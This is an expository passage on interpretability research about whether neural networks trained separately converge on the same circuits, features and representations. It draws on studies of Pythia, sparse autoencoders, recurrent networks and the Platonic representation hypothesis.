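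Chughtai and colleagues later distinguished two forms of the hypothesis. Strong universality is the claim that the same features and circuits arise in all models trained in similar ways. Weak universality is the claim that models share only underlying principles, which each implements in a somewhat arbitrary way. The networks they trained to combine permutations supported the weak form. Every network seemed to rely on matrices that represent the permutations, but which matrices it used, how many it used and the order in which it learned them varied with the random seed and the training settings.

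The weak form is much harder to refute, because a vague enough principle will fit any set of networks. It is informative only if the shared principle predicts something about a network nobody has examined. The account of modular addition does this by predicting roughly how many frequencies a network will need.

### Circuits across training and size

*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) was an early test of universality in language models. The team used the Pythia models because their developers had published 154 saved versions of each, from the first training step to the last. They traced circuits in models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters on four simple tasks: the "Mary" and "John" task, choosing a pronoun to fit a name, making a verb agree with its subject, and completing a phrase such as "from the year 1732 to the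 year 17" with a later year.

The researchers used gradients to estimate how much corrupting each connection would change the output, because patching every connection in so many models would have taken too long. They then looked for the smallest set of high-scoring connections that preserved at least 80% of the model's performance.

The same types of attention head appeared at similar points in training whatever the model's size. Most models formed induction heads soon after 2 billion tokens, and name movers between 2 and 8 billion. But individual heads changed roles. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head became a name mover after 4 billion tokens and suddenly lost that role at 30 billion. Near the end of training, another head replaced the one that contributed most to predicting the next item in a sequence, such as Friday after Thursday. The model's performance stayed about the same.

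Tigges and colleagues checked whether the algorithm had changed along with the heads. They worked out the three steps of the "Mary" and "John" circuit at the end of training. Then, for other saved versions and larger models, they calculated

importance of a step = (effect of ablating the expected heads) / (effect of ablating everything that could feed into that step)

The scores were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the final step, and they didn't shift sharply when heads swapped roles. This looks like one mechanism that stays the same while the heads carrying it out change. But at a score of 50%, half of the effect comes from heads that the description leaves out, so the network could also be using other routes.

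The circuits in larger models used more components, and the smallest model that learned the task lacked one type of head found in the others. The evidence is also limited to easy tasks and a single family of models with the same architecture and training data. Tigges and colleagues think that harder tasks, which allow more algorithms, could well show less agreement. Even on an easy task, they found that copy suppression heads, which make words that have already appeared less likely, lower the probability of the correct name in GPT-2 but of the wrong name in Pythia.

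### Five ways in which circuits can correspond

Pythia's developers have since released nine seeds each for several of the smaller models, so researchers can separate the effect of the seed from that of size. Sean Trott used them in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, after asking what it would mean for two models to have the same circuit. Heads are numbered arbitrarily within a layer, so "head 2 in layer 4" need not do the same job in every model. Trott proposes five other kinds of correspondence that might hold.

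- **Functional:** the components do the same job, so that removing them changes the behaviour in a similar way.
- **Developmental:** they form at a similar point in training.
- **Positional:** they sit in the same layer, or at a similar relative depth.
- **Relational:** they interact with other components in the same way.
- **Configurational:** they occupy similar regions of the space of weights or activations.

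Trott treats functional correspondence as the minimum for calling two circuits the same, and the other four as further evidence. But circuits with different mechanisms can also correspond functionally. Both versions of the induction head pass the same functional test, but they differ relationally, because the earlier head passes on a token's identity in one and its position in the other. Relational correspondence is therefore better evidence of whether two models share a mechanism than functional correspondence is.

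The experiment looked for previous-token heads, which are simple and useful enough that even small models should have them. It covered four sizes of Pythia, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with nine seeds each. Trott gave the models sentences from ten English stories and scored each head h by the average share of attention that each token gave to the one before it:

R_h = (1 / (n − 1)) Σ A_h(i, i−1), summed over i = 2 to n

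Here n is the number of tokens in the sentence and A_h(i, i−1) is the attention from token i to token i − 1. Trott repeated this at 16 points in training and followed the highest-scoring head in each model.

Strong previous-token attention appeared at a very consistent time, around step 1,000 (about 2 billion tokens), and a single curve explained 95% of the variation across all 36 models. The training curves of two seeds of the same size correlated at 0.99 on average, against 0.95 for models of different sizes. These correlations are less impressive than they seem, because any two curves that stay flat and then rise at about the same step will correlate strongly. Most of the 16 measurements also came from the first 1,000 of 143,000 steps, so they provide little evidence about the later period in which Tigges and colleagues saw heads change function.

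Size made a systematic difference. In larger models, previous-token attention appeared slightly earlier, grew faster and reached a higher peak.

The location of the heads was much less consistent. In the smallest model, they tended to form in layer 3 or layer 4, depending on the seed. Even their relative depth varied widely between models of different sizes, apart from some tendency towards the middle layers. Using other measures of previous-token attention also changed Trott's results for position, but not those for timing.

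This evidence doesn't establish what the heads do, because an attention pattern shows where a head reads from but not what it copies or whether later layers use it. A head could attend to the previous token in every sentence and contribute nothing to the predictions. In *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, Trott describes the measure as purely behavioural and says that identifying a head's function would take a causal intervention. For example, one could ablate the top-scoring head in each of the 36 models and check whether the induction heads stop finding their matches. This would test both functional and relational correspondence.

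### Recurrent networks that diverge

The clearest evidence of divergence comes from recurrent networks. Neuroscientists train these networks on the same tasks they give animals, then compare the networks' activity with the animals' brain activity. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) reports that networks trained on the same task fall into a handful of types, and points out that the comparison with brains assumes each task has only one solution. Some differences appeared only when the researchers tested how the networks extrapolated beyond their training. In a two-neuron network, they could trace the final solution back to the starting connections.

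Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, measured how much 3,400 networks trained on four tasks varied at three levels: their behaviour, the way their activity changes over time, and their weights. *Degeneracy along the sensorimotor hierarchy* (2026) highlights their finding that a more demanding task made the networks more alike at a higher level but their weights more varied.

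Whether harder tasks make networks converge depends on the level at which the networks are described. Because of weight symmetries, networks can vary more in their weights without using different mechanisms.

Networks can also converge on one part of a mechanism and differ in the rest. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) describes networks trained to switch between four rhythms named after bands of brain waves. In most runs, a largely separate group of neurons produced the theta rhythm. The other three rhythms shared neurons in ways that differed from run to run, and the networks also switched between rhythms in different ways. According to the paper, this is probably because the task constrains the theta rhythm more tightly. If so, it may be too crude to ask whether two whole networks have the same mechanism, and researchers would do better to compare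 them part by part.

### Different features from one network

Some apparent divergence comes from the tool researchers use to inspect a network. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained several sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into features. They used the same model and the same data in the same order, changing only the autoencoder's seed.

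Features have no natural order, so Paulo and Belrose used an algorithm to match them one-to-one between the two autoencoders, making the pairs as similar as possible overall. Each feature has one vector that determines which activations it responds to and another that determines what it adds when the autoencoder reconstructs the activations. The researchers counted a feature as shared if matching by either vector gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 for both vectors (identical directions score 1).

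By this standard, two autoencoders for the 160-million-parameter Pythia model shared 42% of their features, and two larger ones for Llama 3 8B shared 30%. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine autoencoders for the Pythia model, about 35% of the features in each still appeared in none of the others.

Many of the features that only one autoencoder learned were interpretable. One detected abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its closest match in the other autoencoder responded to single characters or short fragments inside longer words. A single training run is therefore likely to miss some features a researcher would want to know about.

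The overlap fell when the autoencoders had more features and rose with longer training. Earlier studies had found more than 90% overlap in GPT-2, but they used smaller autoencoders of an older design, which Paulo and Belrose also found to be more stable. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) likewise warns that similar functional behaviour does not guarantee reproducible features.

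These differences are closer to non-identifiability than to multiple realization, because the network under study never changed. They still matter when comparing networks. Suppose a researcher trains one autoencoder on each of two models and finds that 30% of the features match. Two autoencoders trained on a single model might match no better, so the researcher needs to measure that baseline before drawing any conclusion about whether the models differ.

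### Similar representations are not similar mechanisms

Comparisons can also exaggerate how much two networks have in common. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue that AI models are converging in how they represent data. As vision and language models grow, they become more similar in which items they represent as close together and which as far apart. For example, if a vision model's activations for pictures of a cat and a lynx are similar, and both differ greatly from its activations for a picture of a truck, a language model's activations for captions of the three pictures should show the same pattern. They suggest that the models are approaching a shared statistical model of reality, which they call the platonic representation, after Plato's idea of an ideal reality behind appearances.

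The hypothesis is about the distances between representations. A course page from Bau Lab, a research group that studies the internals of neural networks, distinguishes this from the stronger claim that models converge on the same vectors. Neither claim is about mechanisms, because a mechanism includes the steps that produce and use a representation as well as the representation itself.

Networks trained on modular addition can have the same representation but different algorithms, or the reverse. Two networks can place the numbers on identical circles and then combine them differently, as the MLP that adds its inputs and the MLP that concatenates them may do. Two networks that run the same algorithm on different frequencies will place different numbers close together, because numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle can be close on another.

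Critics doubt even the claim that separately trained networks converge on the same representations. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compares language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters using a standard similarity score. The average score was 0.612 for trained models but 0.864 for models with random weights, so much of the similarity may come from the architecture rather than learning. The paper concludes that language models converge on a shared representation of their input but not on how they reason about it. It compares this pattern to mammals, whose early visual areas are similar across species while their systems for planning and movement differ.

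The figure for random weights shows that a high score means little without a baseline. Huh and colleagues could still be right that trained models become more alike as they improve, even if all of them are less alike than untrained ones.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger et al., 2026) challenges the hypothesis on technical grounds, and *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises a philosophical objection, the disjunction problem. If a feature activates for horses and for cows seen in poor light, it might represent "horse" and sometimes be wrong, or "horse or dimly lit cow" and always be right. A similarity score cannot distinguish these cases, so two models could match closely without representing the same thing. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that there is also no consensus on what the representations are supposed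 to be converging to.

Trott suggests that if the Platonic hypothesis is right, larger and better models might converge on similar mechanisms too. The study of previous-token heads slightly supports this, since the timing agreed more closely between larger models. But similar timing is only weak evidence of a shared mechanism, and a shared representation makes a shared mechanism more plausible without establishing it.

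### Testing for a shared mechanism without finding it

Sun and Toneva devised a test meant to compare two models without explaining how either works. It measures the similarity between their representations against a baseline built from other networks that share the mechanism. The test is based on the principle that two interpretations, or descriptions of a mechanism, are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Nobody can list all those networks, so the test uses a sample.

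The samples are the variants described earlier, which differ from the original model only in components that don't matter for the task. To make them for the "Mary" and "John" task, Sun and Toneva ran the model on a sentence with the names swapped, then copied the outputs of heads outside the circuit into a run on the original sentence. A comparison scores 1 if the first model's variant is at least as close to the first model, after a linear transformation, as the second model is, and 0 otherwise. Each round includes a second comparison with the two models' roles swapped.

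After n rounds, with s as the total of all the scores,

congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|

Ten rounds give 20 comparisons. If the variant is closer in 10 of them, s/n is 1 and congruity is 1. If it is closer in 17, s/n is 1.7 and congruity is 0.3.

The trial with hand-designed mechanisms is the best evidence that the test works. One of the six mechanisms sorted the list and checked that odd and even numbers alternated. Another replaced each number with a count of the smaller numbers in the list and looked for duplicates. The versions of each mechanism ranged from two to six layers and from 32 to 2,048 vector dimensions, so a shared architecture alone could not explain the high scores for shared mechanisms.

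The results for real language models are harder to interpret. The GPT-2 and Pythia families scored low against each other and use different circuits, but they also differ in training data and architecture, either of which could make their representations differ. A stricter test would compare models from one family that had learned different mechanisms, such as the language models that Li, Guo and Andreas trained to track permutations.

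In a third experiment, Sun and Toneva compared two tasks within GPT-2, labelling parts of speech and predicting the next token in ordinary text. Congruity was 0.48 over all tokens and about the same for articles and prepositions. It was clearly higher when the next token was a closing bracket or the punctuation at the end of a sentence. Sun and Toneva had expected this because predicting these tokens depends mainly on grammar. The test might therefore help split a complex ability into parts that resemble simpler tasks.

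Sun and Toneva also prove a result about when similar representations imply similar mechanisms. In simplified form,

difference between mechanisms ≤ spread of the first + spread of the second + difference between representations + error terms

The "spread" of a mechanism is the greatest distance between any two of its implementations. When the spread is large, the right-hand side stays large even if the two models' representations match perfectly. Similar representations are therefore good evidence of a shared mechanism only when there are few ways to implement it.

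The proof makes four assumptions:

1. A small change in a model's circuit changes its representations by a proportionally small amount.
2. The two models give similar outputs on the task.
3. The distance between two implementations depends only on certain components that researchers can observe.
4. Researchers can recover the state of those components, at least approximately, from the representations.

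The second is easy to check, but the others are harder to verify in a large model. The practical test also assumes that linear transformations capture the relevant similarities, though Sun and Toneva say that other measures could replace the linear one.

The choice of variants also determines how detailed the comparison is. For example, two modular addition networks might use different frequencies. If the variants change only the first network's unused components, they keep its frequencies, so the second network will probably score near 0. If the variants include networks with other frequencies, the same pair could score near 1. Sun and Toneva acknowledge that the level of comparison depends entirely on the interventions that produce the variants, so a researcher has to decide beforehand which differences to ignore.

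In principle, the researcher only needs to know which components are unimportant, which is much easier than finding a minimal circuit. But if either of two components can do a job alone, both will look unimportant when tested separately, and a variant that altered both would no longer have the original mechanism. Researchers also can't tell from a high score what the shared mechanism is. But if they have already explained a small model, they could apply that explanation to a larger one that matches it.

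### Which mechanisms recur

The mechanisms that recur most widely operate close to the input. Researchers have found curve detectors in several vision architectures and induction heads in language models of many sizes. Trott suggests that induction heads succeed because they work directly on tokens, and finding earlier repetitions is an obvious way to predict the next one. Induction heads also correspond across models in four of the five ways Trott distinguishes, and Trott knows of no study that has tested the fifth, configurational correspondence. Even so, the models share only the function and the general plan, since some match labels and others match positions.

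Circuits for particular tasks have recurred within model families more than between them. The circuit that completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary" is broadly the same in Pythia models of different sizes, while two sizes of GPT-2 share another version. In modular addition, networks repeatedly learn to represent numbers as points on several circles and combine the evidence from them, but the frequencies of the circles are different each time.

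Networks trained from different random seeds often form the same kind of attention head in different layers, which is only a difference in location. Researchers have also found differences in the computation itself, in recurrent networks and in language models that track permutations. There is little evidence either way for complex abilities such as multi-step reasoning, because most developers release only one training run of each model.
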